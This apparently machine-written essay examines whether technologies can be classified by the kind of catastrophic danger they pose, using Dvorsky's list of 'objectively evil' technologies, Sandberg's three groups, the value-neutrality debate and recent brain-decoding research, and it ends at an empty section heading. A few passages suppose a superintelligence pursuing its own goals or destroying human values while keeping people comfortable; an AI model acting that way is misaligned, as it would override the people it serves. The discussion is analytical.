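# Whether technologies can be classified by the kind of catastrophic or existential danger they pose

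## What it means to classify a technology by its danger

Technologies differ in the kind of harm they can do as well as in the amount. For example, nerve gas kills people, while a surveillance network can take away everyone's freedom to speak without killing anyone. Since the 1940s, lawmakers, disaster agencies, psychologists and philosophers have sorted such dangers into classes, mostly to decide which technologies to ban, license or monitor.

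Classifying technologies by their danger can produce groupings that look strange. *Objectively evil technology*, by the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, describes a list the writer George Dvorsky made of ten technologies he thought nobody should ever build. The list includes both weaponised pathogens and mind-reading devices. A weaponised pathogen could kill millions of people, whereas a mind-reading device need not injure anyone; the worry is that a totalitarian government would know what its citizens think. What do the two have in common that would justify putting them on one list?

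Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) faced much the same question about *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which covers dangers from volcanoes and pandemics to nuclear accidents and worldwide tyranny. They asked whether the book made more sense than one on gardening, matrix algebra and the history of Byzantium. They defended it partly on the grounds that different dangers can cause harm in similar ways. A pandemic and an act of nuclear terrorism, for example, would both do much of their damage by breaking down social order. They also argued that attention is scarce, and that someone who studies one danger at a time may overlook a worse one, or guard against the first in a way that creates a second.

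Those are good reasons for studying many dangers together, but they do not show that dangers come in kinds. Showing that requires a classification, or taxonomy. Both terms here mean a set of classes with a rule that assigns items to them.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Hazard* defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, property damage, social and economic disruption or environmental degradation. Risk combines the possible harm with its likelihood.

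Smallpox virus in a locked freezer is a hazard whether or not the lock is secure. Hazard is only one of the four components of risk in UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), along with exposure, vulnerability and capacity. Here, exposure means the people an escaped virus could reach, vulnerability means their lack of immunity, and capacity means the vaccines and hospitals available.

Baum (2009), in a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives a shorter general definition of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude. By this definition, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 million deaths is as great a risk as 10,000 certain deaths.

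People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) points out that "risk" is used both for the chance of a bad event and for whatever might cause it. UNDRR's own notes describe each hazard partly by its frequency and probability, so they don't fully separate hazard from likelihood. Below, "hazard" means the cause, and "risk" always includes the likelihood.

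### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm on a world scale, from which recovery may be possible. The 1918 influenza pandemic is a standard example of such a catastrophe. The threshold varies by author. Bostrom and Cirkovic would count a pandemic that killed 10 million people but not an earthquake that killed 10,000, and they deliberately left the range between vague. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, so an event could qualify without killing anyone.

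An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid the size of the one that ended the dinosaurs would pose such a risk. The second half of the definition needs more explaining, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, supplies examples:

- a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation;
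- an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the whole world;
- climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people from then on.

Greaves also shows why extinction alone is a poor definition of existential catastrophe. Humanity will eventually die out, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so the catastrophe must be dying out early. And if humans evolved into another species with minds as rich as ours, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct without any obvious loss.

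American law nevertheless uses the narrower definition. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), "existential risk" means the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found only one scholar who used so narrow a definition, although they note that others in the field describe it as the usual one. If the mind-reading device helped a tyranny last forever, it would have caused an existential catastrophe in the philosophers' sense, but under the American statute the tyranny would count at most as a global catastrophe because humanity would survive.

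*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future by three things: whether the species survives, what its civilisation can still do, and how much meaningful agency people keep. The three need not share a scale, and the paper argues against ranking all outcomes by a single measure of badness. A world under permanent thought surveillance, for example, might do well on the first two and very badly on the third, and a death toll would not measure that loss.

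### Disvalue, autonomy and dual use

Disvalue means states that are bad in themselves, above all extreme suffering. If a machine could feel and spent years in pain, that would be a case of disvalue even if no human was harmed or found out. Philosophers call the most extreme cases suffering risks, which Vold and Harris, following earlier authors, describe as risks of suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far.

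A threat to autonomy is a danger to people's ability to think, choose and act for themselves. An example is an employer scanning job applicants' brains for sympathy with trade unions. Threats to autonomy can overlap with disvalue. Bostrom and Cirkovic mention permanent, extreme forms of slavery or mind control as conditions that many theories of value rank below death.

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a think tank's briefing on the report of the same name, cites a test in which OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Such help would be as useful to someone who wanted to build a biological weapon as to someone developing vaccines.

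### What exactly one sorts

Before asking which class a technology belongs to, one has to check that the scheme sorts technologies. Some schemes instead sort uses, hazards, accidents, scenarios, actors or outcomes. What a scheme sorts is its unit of classification, and changing the unit can completely change the answer, as it does for nuclear technology.

If we classify nuclear technology as a whole, we can say little more about its danger than that it is "dual use". Brey (2017) lists it among entrenched technologies, which have many established products and familiar uses. Nuclear technology includes power stations, medical isotopes and warheads, and no single kind of danger covers them all.

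Classifying nuclear technology by its uses separates the reactor from the bomb. UNDRR lists nuclear radiation as an example of a technological hazard, alongside dam failures and chemical spills, so its classification clearly covers a leaking reactor. It doesn't cover a bomb dropped in a war, because UNDRR's definition excludes armed conflict, which it leaves to international humanitarian law and national legislation.

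A single scenario can fit more than one category. Bostrom and Cirkovic divide their book into risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts, and they put the chapter on nuclear war under hostile acts. But if a false alarm led one government to launch its missiles, the war would fit just as well under unintended consequences, because nobody meant to start it. The editors say the division is "for convenience only".

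Technologies can also be classified by the outcome of the catastrophe they might cause. In a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could darken the sky and cool the climate (a "nuclear winter"), and harvests could fail. By this criterion, nuclear war belongs with asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions, which would also fill the atmosphere with soot and aerosols. Stored food would help after any of these disasters, but a disarmament treaty would help only with nuclear war. The outcome also affects how grave the danger is. According to Vold and Harris, nuclear arsenals clearly pose a global catastrophic risk, but experts consider extinction fairly unlikely, and it would more likely result from ruined land and scarcity than from the explosions themselves.

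Brey (2012) already separates such levels in the ethics of emerging information technology, asking different ethical questions about the technology, the artifacts made with it and their applications. Scenarios and outcomes are further levels beyond applications. UNDRR's *The DRR glossary* uses the hazard as its unit instead. It describes 282 hazards individually, and technologies appear only as sources of some of them.

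So two schemes may put one technology in different classes without contradicting each other. They may simply be sorting different things.

### Four tests for a classification

A classification can be neat and still be of no use. Four tests help to tell:

1. Every item has a class.
2. No item has more than one class.
3. Different people, working separately, assign the items alike.
4. Knowing an item's class tells one something further about it, such as which safeguard works.

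The four tests used here come from *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes* (Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen, 2023), which reviewed 324 publications on software engineering and information systems and identified seven attributes of a good taxonomy. The paper calls these four comprehensiveness, mutual exclusiveness, reliability and explanatory power. The other three are how well a taxonomy distinguishes its items, how concise it is and how easily it can be extended. The paper tried the attributes on only six taxonomies, but found no sign that the attributes depend on a taxonomy's subject.

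The first test is to count the items that fit none of a scheme's categories. The count is fair only within the domain the scheme was designed for. For example, UNDRR's hazard scheme leaves out the wartime bomb because its definition excludes war, which is a fault only when somebody uses the scheme to sort weapons.

One can assess the second by counting the items that fit in two categories. UNDRR concedes that tsunamis are hard to categorise, because undersea earthquakes trigger them but the damage comes from coastal flooding.

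The third test is demanding. When Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen separately extracted information on taxonomy quality from the same publications, they recorded essentially the same thing in 165 of 252 cases, and in 225 of 270 cases for a second, larger set of papers. They were copying or summarising existing text. Judging whether a future device would threaten autonomy leaves far more room to differ. Sandberg makes a related point about the kinds of danger: "extinct means extinct", whereas people may be mistaken about what has value and how much autonomy matters.

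The fourth test matters most for policy. The 2025 work on catastrophic AI risks is built around it. It describes each risk by a set of attributes and uses them to identify management measures that suit any risk with those attributes.

A scheme may fail the second test and still pass the fourth. Planners who class tsunamis as a geological hazard know to install instruments that detect undersea earthquakes, while those who class them as a coastal hazard know to plan evacuation routes to high ground. Both classes are right, and each suggests a safeguard that the other would not, so forcing tsunamis into one class would lose information. Similarly, the "flammable" and "toxic" labels on a drum of solvent alert a fire crew to different precautions.

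A scheme can also pass three of the four tests without providing any information about danger. For example, if technologies are sorted by the first letter of their English names, every technology has a class, none has more than one, and people will agree on which class it belongs to.

Overlap does cause harm in some settings, though. If a law bans one class and licenses another, a regulator can't follow both rules for an item that belongs to both classes. Anyone who adds up deaths or costs class by class will also count that item's share twice. How serious it is to fail the second test therefore depends on what people want the classes for.

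### Four technologies to try in every scheme

Schemes with different units are hard to compare in the abstract. It helps to put the same few items through each of them and see where they land. The four test technologies all come from Dvorsky's list:

- weaponised pathogens: disease agents that someone has selected, altered or prepared for use as a weapon;
- artificial superintelligence: a machine intellect that far outperforms human beings in practically every field;
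- mind-reading devices: instruments that work out what a person is thinking from the activity of the brain;
- conscious machines: machines that have experiences, and so might suffer.

These examples cover all three dangers that Sandberg finds in the list: mass death or extinction (pathogens and superintelligence), threats to autonomy (mind-reading devices), and disvalue (conscious machines).

This report uses two examples of technologies that could cause mass death, a pathogen and a superintelligence, because they would kill in very different ways. A pathogen spreads without a plan, and only after someone releases it or lets it escape. A superintelligence might pursue its own goals, and it would also have many peaceful uses. A classification that does not distinguish between them is probably too coarse to guide safeguards.

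Conscious machines are hard to classify by danger because the machine itself may be the victim. UNDRR's definition of a hazard covers harm to life and health, property, society and the environment. Damage to a machine could perhaps count as harm to property, but the definition has no category for the machine's pain.

Few of the people who devised these schemes had all four technologies in mind. Where they classified one of them, the classification appears under their names. All other classifications are this report's own applications of each scheme's rule as stated, and the people who devised the scheme might disagree with them.

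## Dvorsky's ten technologies and Sandberg's three kinds of danger

George Dvorsky wrote his list for io9, a website about science and science fiction. The article, which Gizmodo also published, probably dates from 2014, because it treats the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that year about artificial intelligence as recent news. The table shows the danger Dvorsky names for each technology and the group in which Sandberg puts it.

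| | Technology | Danger according to Dvorsky | Sandberg's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weaponised nanotechnology | Microscopic machines copy themselves and use up the planet's resources | Mass death or extinction |
| 2 | Conscious machines | Software suffers, or does forced labour | Disvalue |
| 3 | Artificial superintelligence | Humans are at the mercy of a far more capable intellect | Mass death or extinction |
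| 4 | Time travel | Paradoxes, contaminated timelines and contact between very different civilisations | None |
| 5 | Mind-reading devices | A police state punishes "thought crimes" | Threat to autonomy |
| 6 | Brain-hacking devices | Outsiders alter people's minds without their knowledge or consent | Threat to autonomy |
| 7 | Autonomous robots designed to kill humans | Robots kill the wrong people, and an arms race produces robots that nobody can defeat | Mass death or extinction |
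| 8 | Weaponised pathogens | Someone rebuilds or modifies a deadly virus and releases it | Mass death or extinction |
| 9 | Virtual prisons and punishment | Prisoners serve sentences of hundreds or thousands of years | Disvalue |
| 10 | Hell engineering | Someone builds an artificial world of almost unlimited anguish | Disvalue |

The support for these entries varies. For nanotechnology, Dvorsky relies on the theorist Robert Freitas, who estimated that in the worst case self-replicating machines would take about 20 months to consume the living world. Freitas thought this was enough warning to mount a defence, but Dvorsky still wants a moratorium. For mind reading, the evidence is an experiment in which Dutch scientists used brain scans to work out which letters a person was looking at. That is much less than reading memories at a distance, and Dvorsky expects devices that can do so only once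 human brains are much more closely linked to the internet.

The case against conscious machines is a moral argument. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2003 that the first machines with experiences would probably have serious mental deficits, would feel those deficits, and would have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. The futurist Louie Helm added that consciousness is unnecessary for the work people want done, since a computer can add up a million spreadsheet columns without getting bored.

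On virtual prisons, Dvorsky quotes the ethicist Rebecca Roache's calculation that if a computer ran a copy of a criminal's mind a million times faster than normal, the copy could serve 1,000 years in under nine hours. Roache was exploring what might become possible and did not recommend this punishment.

Dvorsky noted that many of these technologies could also do much good, so he distinguished the technologies from their misuse. Nanotechnology, for example, could end scarcity and clean up the environment, or it could destroy the planet. He concluded that people should develop such technologies safely, but should also recognise when the benefits of a line of research do not justify pursuing it, as he suggested might be true of superintelligence. But he also called some technologies "objectively evil".

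Dvorsky's wording partly determines which technologies belong on his list. "Weaponised pathogens" and "robots designed to kill humans" include a harmful purpose, whereas "mind-reading devices" and "conscious machines" only describe what something can do. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may keep the same virus, but by Dvorsky's wording only the weapons programme has an item from the list. He doesn't keep to that wording, since he also worries that a virus made for defensive research could escape.

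### Three groups and a leftover

A reader of Dvorsky's article asked who would be responsible for classifying and preventing objectively evil technology. In *Objectively evil technology*, Sandberg answered that people with doctorates in philosophy would be. He said he did not have such a doctorate, but he attempted a classification himself.

Sandberg sorted the technologies by what makes their results bad. Nanotechnology, superintelligence, killer robots and pathogens could all cause a great many deaths or human extinction. Conscious machines, virtual prisons and hell engineering create very bad experiences, whether for people, copies of people or machines. Mind reading exposes a person's thoughts and brain hacking changes them, so both interfere with the person's control over their own mind.

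Sandberg leaves time travel out of his classification because he knows of no plausible physics in which time travel itself is dangerous. Dvorsky's evidence for the danger comes largely from films, and Sandberg replies that writers invent such dangers to move the plot along. Dvorsky also claims that contact between very different civilisations could not end well, which Sandberg considers arguable, citing Japan. Sandberg can imagine time travel damaging people's sense of free will, or time loops allowing computation so powerful that it led to superintelligence.

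Leaving time travel out is reasonable, because a classification of dangers only has to cover things that are dangerous. But if Sandberg's two speculations are right, time travel would belong in two groups. It would be a threat to autonomy because it would damage free will, and a risk of mass death because it could lead to superintelligence.

### Two criteria for an objectively evil technology

Sorting technologies into kinds of danger does not show that anybody should refuse to build them. For that, Sandberg proposes two criteria, and a technology needs to meet only one of them to count as objectively evil:

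1. It predictably and substantially increases existential risk, and its benefits are not commensurate.
2. It predictably and significantly increases death, suffering or other kinds of disvalue, and its benefits are not commensurate.

The first criterion reflects Sandberg's view that the listed technologies have existential risk, or something close to it, in common. The second covers lesser disasters. Neither criterion includes autonomy, although it is one of his three groups. Suppose a government used a mind-reading device on its citizens for ten years and then fell from power. The device would probably not meet the first criterion, because the tyranny was temporary. It would meet the second only if the fear it caused was bad enough, or if losing one's autonomy is itself a kind of disvalue.

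The word "predictably" excludes technologies that turn out badly in ways nobody could foresee. Sandberg does not think it was immoral to develop those. He does expect developers to think carefully about likely uses, and says that anyone whose baby-tickling machine involves black holes has good reason to be cautious.

"Commensurate" causes him more difficulty. He asks whether halving the risk from nuclear and biological weapons would justify doubling the risk from superintelligence. If both risks are small, the total is roughly their sum, so the exchange reduces it only if the risk from weapons starts at more than twice the risk from superintelligence. If weapons carried a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence a 1% risk, the total would fall from about 11% to 7%. With the two figures reversed, it would rise from about 11% to 20.5%. These percentages are only illustrative,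 and the calculation is of little use to people who disagree about the real ones.

Some benefits differ in kind from the risk. A physics experiment might carry a tiny risk of destroying humanity but produce knowledge that people would value for as long as humanity lasts. Under the "maxipok" principle of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, that knowledge would count for little or nothing. Others would give it more weight, and Sandberg's criterion does not resolve this disagreement.

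He finds a similar disagreement in the debate over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them. He also takes the debate to suggest that institutions can help manage the balance and that new inventions can reduce a risk. A dangerous technology may become acceptable if a safeguard arrives first, so the same device could be objectively evil in one decade and permissible in the next.

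The third difficult word is "significantly". Sandberg gives a United Nations figure of 15,000 to 20,000 deaths from landmines a year and puts annual road deaths at about 1.2 million, so cars kill at least 60 times as many people. If we judged technologies by deaths alone, we would have to condemn cars first. Sandberg still thinks a case can be made against landmines, and that people may accept cars because their benefits outweigh the deaths.

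### Why intention is not enough

A more obvious difference between a landmine and a car is that the landmine is meant to hurt people. Even an army that only wants to keep people out of a field relies on the mine's ability to injure them. Sandberg therefore considers replacing "predictably" in the second criterion with "intentionally", which he says is closer to how many people think about evil technologies.

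Sandberg decides against this change because he is a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, and he thinks it would excuse designers too easily. Joseph-Ignace Guillotin expected the guillotine to reduce suffering. It may have done so, but Sandberg says it also led to many more deaths. Richard Gatling said he invented his rapid-firing gun to make armies smaller, reduce deaths from combat and disease, and show how futile war is. Under the amended criterion, neither invention would be evil, whatever its results.

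Sandberg takes the same approach to autonomous weapons. Some critics object that a machine without moral understanding should never decide who lives or dies. He replies that a landmine that tried to recognise civilians and not explode near them would be better than one that killed anyone who stepped on it. He thinks a device's general harmfulness matters more than its lack of morals. He also expects human dignity to fail as a criterion, but he keeps dignity and intention as useful rules of thumb, because nobody should want much ingenuity to go into better ways of degrading people.

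His examples show that good intentions don't excuse a harmful invention, but not that bad intentions are irrelevant. If a government orders a device for torturing prisoners, that purpose is good evidence of how the device will be used, so intention can help establish that the harm is predictable.

### Why extinction is the easiest of the three

Unlike extinction, the other two groups depend on judgements about what is good for people, and Sandberg gives reasons to doubt both. With disvalue, we might count something that does not matter. Perhaps suffering has no moral importance and we only think it does, in which case hell engineering would not be as horrific as it appears, though Sandberg knows this sounds crazy. It is easier to imagine overlooking something that does matter. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama feared that human enhancement technologies might damage a mysterious "Factor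 X" that gives people their dignity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects that argument but suggests there may be many "quiet" values that get less attention than "loud" ones such as relieving suffering. Few people suffer in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, so a classification based only on suffering would miss whatever makes most readers feel that something has gone badly wrong there.

Sandberg says many superintelligence scenarios end badly because it is hard to give a machine the full range of human values, including those we would notice only after losing them. A superintelligence might therefore keep everybody alive and comfortable and still destroy much of what makes life good.

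Other doubts concern autonomy. Western philosophy often describes people as separate individuals with free will, but real people depend heavily on their brains and on those around them. If this description is wrong, it is unclear why it should matter so much when a machine reads or changes someone's thoughts.

Sandberg's answer draws on the writer David Brin's defence of the open society. A society that cannot criticise itself cannot correct its mistakes, so it tends to become corrupt and inefficient, and to serve whoever is in charge. Mind reading could silence critics before they spoke. Mind control could give everyone the same preferences, so that they all made the same mistake at once, much as one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety of wheat. Sandberg allows that a group mind might keep the benefits of individuality in some other form.

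On this argument, autonomy is valuable mainly for its effects, so the danger of a mind-reading device depends on whether it silences criticism. A paralysed patient who used one to speak would gain autonomy and might start criticising the government. Those who think autonomy is valuable in itself would object to secret mind reading even in a well-run country where nobody acted on the results. People who agree on all the facts about a device could therefore disagree about whether it belongs in this group.

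### Can a technology itself be bad?

Calling a technology evil assumes that the technology itself can be bad, not only the people who use it. Patrick Lin, director of the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University, defends this assumption in Stanford CIS's text of Dvorsky's article, *10 Horrifying Technologies That Should Never Be Allowed To Exist*: "The idea that technology is neutral or amoral is a myth". He argues that designers can build ethics into a device even though it is not a moral agent, and that some technologies, such as gas chambers, were "born from evil" and have no redeeming uses.

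His second argument, which does not depend on the first, is that if a technology is more likely to have bad uses than good ones, that may be a reason not to develop it. Someone who thinks all technology is neutral could accept this, because it only concerns how people will probably use the technology.

The opposing view is familiar from the slogan of the American gun lobby, which *On Guns and other Devices* quotes: guns don't kill people, people do. Philosophers call it the value-neutrality thesis. Its most thorough defender is the philosopher Joseph Pitt. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's main argument as follows:

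1. If an artifact contains values in any interesting sense, we must be able to identify them from the artifact by observation.
2. We cannot do that.
3. Therefore artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt's best-known example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According to a famous account, the planner Robert Moses made them low to keep buses, and the Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport, from reaching the beaches. Historians dispute the story. Pitt says that even if it is true, the racism was in Moses and not in the bridges. He argues that the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed are just numbers on a blueprint, and nobody could tell by looking at them that one is racist.

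Pitt also argues that an artifact would have so many values that it would be arbitrary to pick one as the value it embodies. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, describe his example of a university football stadium. The university's president sees prestige in it, the players see a route to a professional career, and a critic may see a betrayal of what universities are for. An F-16 fighter jet is likewise a weapon to one person and a marvel of engineering to another.

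Miller explains the "trivial sense" with the example of a concrete ceiling. Suppose engineers find a cheaper way to cast one. How sure they must be that the method is safe before they use it depends on how much they value safety compared with cost, so the finished ceiling reflects a value judgement. Pitt accepts this, but says the same is true of every human decision, so we learn nothing special about technology from it.

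Pitt suspects that people who blame technology are avoiding blame themselves. He had earlier attacked the idea that artifacts act on us, remarking in *Ethical Colonialism* (2004) that having to walk around a tree is a poor reason to think the tree has agency.

### The replies to Pitt

Miller rejects both premises. He argues that values can be present without people noticing them, and may be more effective as a result. A bench with raised bars between the seats prevents homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by see only a bench. Investigators can still identify the value, he says, by asking why the bars are there. In his view, an artifact embodies a value if one of its functions reflects that value, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

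He applies this thinking to the Nazi death camps, using the work of the philosopher Eric Katz. The camps' furnaces differed from ordinary crematorium furnaces in ways that are hard to explain without mentioning mass murder. They had more chambers, to burn bodies faster, and they did not keep different people's ashes apart, because nobody expected to hold funerals.

Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that objects last. A planner's prejudice would normally lose its influence when the planner died or public opinion changed, but a low bridge goes on stopping buses. People can also use the neutrality thesis to avoid blame. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later his armaments minister, presented himself as a technical man with no concern for politics. He also admitted exploiting technicians' belief that their work was morally neutral.

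Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees that the thesis is false but finds several of Miller's replies weak. Miller points out that most people overlook the bars on a bench. Heyndels answers that this only shows the value is hard to identify, and Pitt's first premise requires only that identifying it be possible. Miller also says that a danger sign embodies safety because only certain shapes and reflective materials make it work. A defender of neutrality could agree about the shapes and materials and still say that the metal itself does not embody safety.

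Heyndels thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat an artifact as only a physical object. We cannot say that a hammer is broken if we describe only its mass and shape, because we also have to know what it is for. Artifacts have functions, and researchers can discover them from evidence. Historians look for a designer's intentions in documents, and sociologists study effects that nobody intended. The argument over Moses' bridges is an example of such research, even though it has cast doubt on the original story.

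On this account, an artifact embodies a bad value if its designers meant it to do something bad and most people who use it use it for that. Gas chambers meet both conditions. Dynamite shows that intent and use can differ, since by most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend it for killing people, yet people have used it for that. Heyndels says an artifact's value can change if most of its later uses differ morally from its original purpose. He also argues that a device can be unfair without anyone intending it, citing a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

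Costa and Andrade use function to answer the argument from too many values. Someone can throw a chair at an enemy, but it is still for sitting on. Likewise, people may admire a fighter jet for many reasons without changing what its designers made it to do. They add that we can condemn a gas chamber by judging the goal its designers built it to achieve, without having to find values inside it.

That last point makes Pitt's position less attractive, but it also partly supports it. Functions and goals come from people. If an artifact's moral character can change because people start using it differently, as Heyndels allows, then its physical design alone does not determine that character. But the strong claim that artifacts can never be open to moral criticism fails, because a single possible counterexample refutes it and gas chambers are a convincing one. This does not show that all technology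 carries values, or that every item on Dvorsky's list does.

Some critics of neutrality go further. In *Technology and Evil*, Martin (2019) starts from Steven James Bartlett's view that humans have an inbuilt pathology that leads to violence and the destruction of ecosystems, and infers that technologies can embody it too. But humans also make bread ovens and bandages, so we cannot tell which technologies to avoid from a flaw shared by all their makers alone.

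According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher David Morrow argues that technologies are not always neutral, because they change how difficult or expensive people's options are. The secret police once needed thousands of informers to find out what citizens thought. A cheap mind-reading device could do the job with far fewer people, so a government that would never have paid for the informers might be tempted to use it. The device could therefore make tyranny more likely even if objects themselves hold no values.

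### What the dispute changes

Like Morrow's argument, Sandberg's criteria concern what a technology will predictably cause. Pitt could therefore accept them as a guide to what people should build, even if he refused to call the technology evil.

Miller thinks the difference still matters in practice. He imagines that most people have turned into flesh-eating zombies and the survivors consider building gas chambers to kill them. If gas chambers are neutral, engineers must weigh the good uses against the bad, and the good might outweigh the bad in a desperate enough situation. But nobody should build them even then if they are evil in themselves. He compares this with slavery, which we condemn regardless of whether it lowered prices.

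Sandberg is closer to the neutralists on this question than the phrase "objectively evil" suggests. Both his criteria include benefits, so a large enough benefit could justify any technology on the list. Miller's position supports a firmer ban on fewer technologies. It covers a weaponised pathogen, because its makers prepare it to harm people. It gives much less reason to ban a mind-reading device that doctors develop for paralysed patients, or a superintelligence whose builders hope it will cure diseases.

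Conscious machines don't fit the dispute well, because all these arguments treat technology as something people use on one another. A machine could suffer even if its designers meant well and everyone used it for good purposes. Heyndels allows that some human creations may one day deserve recognition as full members of the moral community. Sandberg's second criterion would already apply to a machine that suffers, because it doesn't specify whose suffering counts.

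## Whether the ten technologies stay in their groups, judged by what exists in 2026

Sandberg assigned one kind of danger to each technology on Dvorsky's list except time travel, but Dvorsky's own text links some of them to more than one. In Gizmodo's copy, the passage on killer robots begins with robots shooting the wrong people and ends with humanity "crushed into subservience", which would be a loss of autonomy. Dvorsky also writes that a police state with mind-reading devices would make life "intolerable", which is clearly a case of disvalue. He calls hell engineering another reason to ban superintelligence, while Sandberg puts superintelligence under mass death.

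We can test the groups by asking which of the three harms each technology could cause. The answer depends on how indirect a harm can be and still count. In *Objectively evil technology*, Sandberg mentions a global surveillance state as a possible defence against people who develop biological or nanotechnological weapons. If we blamed the weapons for the surveillance, a virus would count as a threat to autonomy. By similar reasoning, nearly every technology would belong to all three groups.

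A harm therefore counts only if the technology would cause it directly or through an obvious use. Harms from other people's reactions don't count, and neither do harms from threatening to use a weapon, because any weapon can frighten people into obeying. The suffering involved in dying doesn't count as a separate harm, because otherwise every lethal technology would also belong under disvalue.

### Reading the brain

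Dvorsky feared devices that could read people's thoughts and memories at a distance and without their consent. Existing decoders need the person's cooperation and either brain surgery or a large scanner.

Brain-to-language decoders often output text, which makes them seem more alike than they are. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out that a decoder that prints a sentence may have picked it from a list, transcribed it word for word or reconstructed only its meaning. They also distinguish among produced, imagined and heard speech. Several of them work for a company called Uploading Inc, so they may have a stake in the field, but their distinctions help readers judge how much a result proves.

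The most useful brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech. Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with the paralysing disease ALS, has electrodes in his brain that record signals when he tries to talk. According to *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026), he communicated more than 1.9 million words in nearly two years, at about 56 words a minute. The device makes mistakes and is slower than natural speech, but it lets him talk to his wife and answer his daughter.

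Private thoughts are harder to decode. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) asked people with paralysis to imagine saying particular sentences, and decoded the sentences in real time. They then looked for unprompted inner speech. When one participant memorised a row of three arrows, the recordings contained some information about the arrows' order, probably because the participant was silently repeating words such as "up, right, up". When two others counted coloured shapes, the decoded numbers tended to rise.

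Open-ended thought gave much poorer results. When the researchers asked participants to think about something like a favourite film quotation, most of the output was gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers did not publish this output because they could not tell whether it matched what the participants had been thinking.

They did find one privacy problem. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode inner speech better than chance, so an implant might say aloud something its user meant to keep private. Training the decoder to ignore inner speech prevented this with high accuracy, as did a lock that opens only when the user thinks of a keyword. Both remedies protect users from accidental disclosure but would be little help against someone else who controlled the decoder and could retrain it.

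Other teams avoid surgery by using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes Brain2Qwerty v2, which decodes sentences while people type them. In the underlying paper, Zhang, Levy and colleagues say that its accuracy is beginning to reach a level previously associated only with implants. The participants were moving their fingers, however, so the system had help from signals that a person lying still and thinking would not produce.

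Typing also has a rhythm, and a decoder might exploit it without learning anything from the brain. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) describes a check on Brain2Qwerty in which researchers replaced the brain recordings with artificial signals that kept the same timing. Accuracy, with rare and common characters counting equally, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%. Guessing would give about 3.5%, so rhythm explains very little of the result.

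Imagined speech is much harder to decode with MEG. Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) recorded one man silently repeating the digits zero to nine for *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*. A team at the University of Texas decodes the meaning of a story using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. According to UT Austin's *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, the team's decoder works when people hear a story, imagine telling one or watch a silent video.

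| Work | What the researchers decoded | People | Equipment | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunz and colleagues | Sentences people imagined on request | Three people with impaired speech | Electrodes in the brain | Up to 1 hour of imagined speech, plus earlier recordings of attempted speech | 14 to 33 errors per 100 words with a 50-word vocabulary; 26 to 54 with 125,000 words |
| Meta | Sentences people were typing | Nine volunteers | MEG | 10 hours each | 61% of words correct on average; 78% for the best participant |
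| Kwon and colleagues | Imagined digits | One volunteer | MEG | 10,000 attempts, or about 4 hours | 22.6% correct; guessing gives 10% |
| UT Austin | The meaning of stories | Volunteers in a scanner | fMRI | About 16 hours at first; later 1 hour for a new person | Text that conveys the meaning |

The results can't be ranked because the tasks differ so much. Choosing one of ten digits is far easier than writing a sentence, yet the digit decoder was wrong more than three times out of four. Even that score may overstate how well it decodes inner speech, because each digit was on a screen while the man imagined it, and the recordings may include his brain's response to its shape.

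Training time matters as much as accuracy for a police state, which would want to scan people who had never cooperated. The Texas team's first participants lay motionless for about 16 hours listening to podcasts. A new person now needs only an hour of training, but must still lie still and watch short silent films. Meta reports that accuracy keeps rising by roughly the same amount each time the quantity of data doubles, so its system may well improve with more data.

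Scientific American asked two researchers, Alexander Huth and Tomoyasu Horikawa, about the danger to privacy. Both said their decoders required the participant's consent and could not discern private thoughts, though Huth worried that later ones might be useful for surveillance, manipulation or discrimination. For now, decoders need consent partly because a person can spoil a scan by moving. That protection would disappear if a decoder worked on people who resisted.

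### Altering the brain

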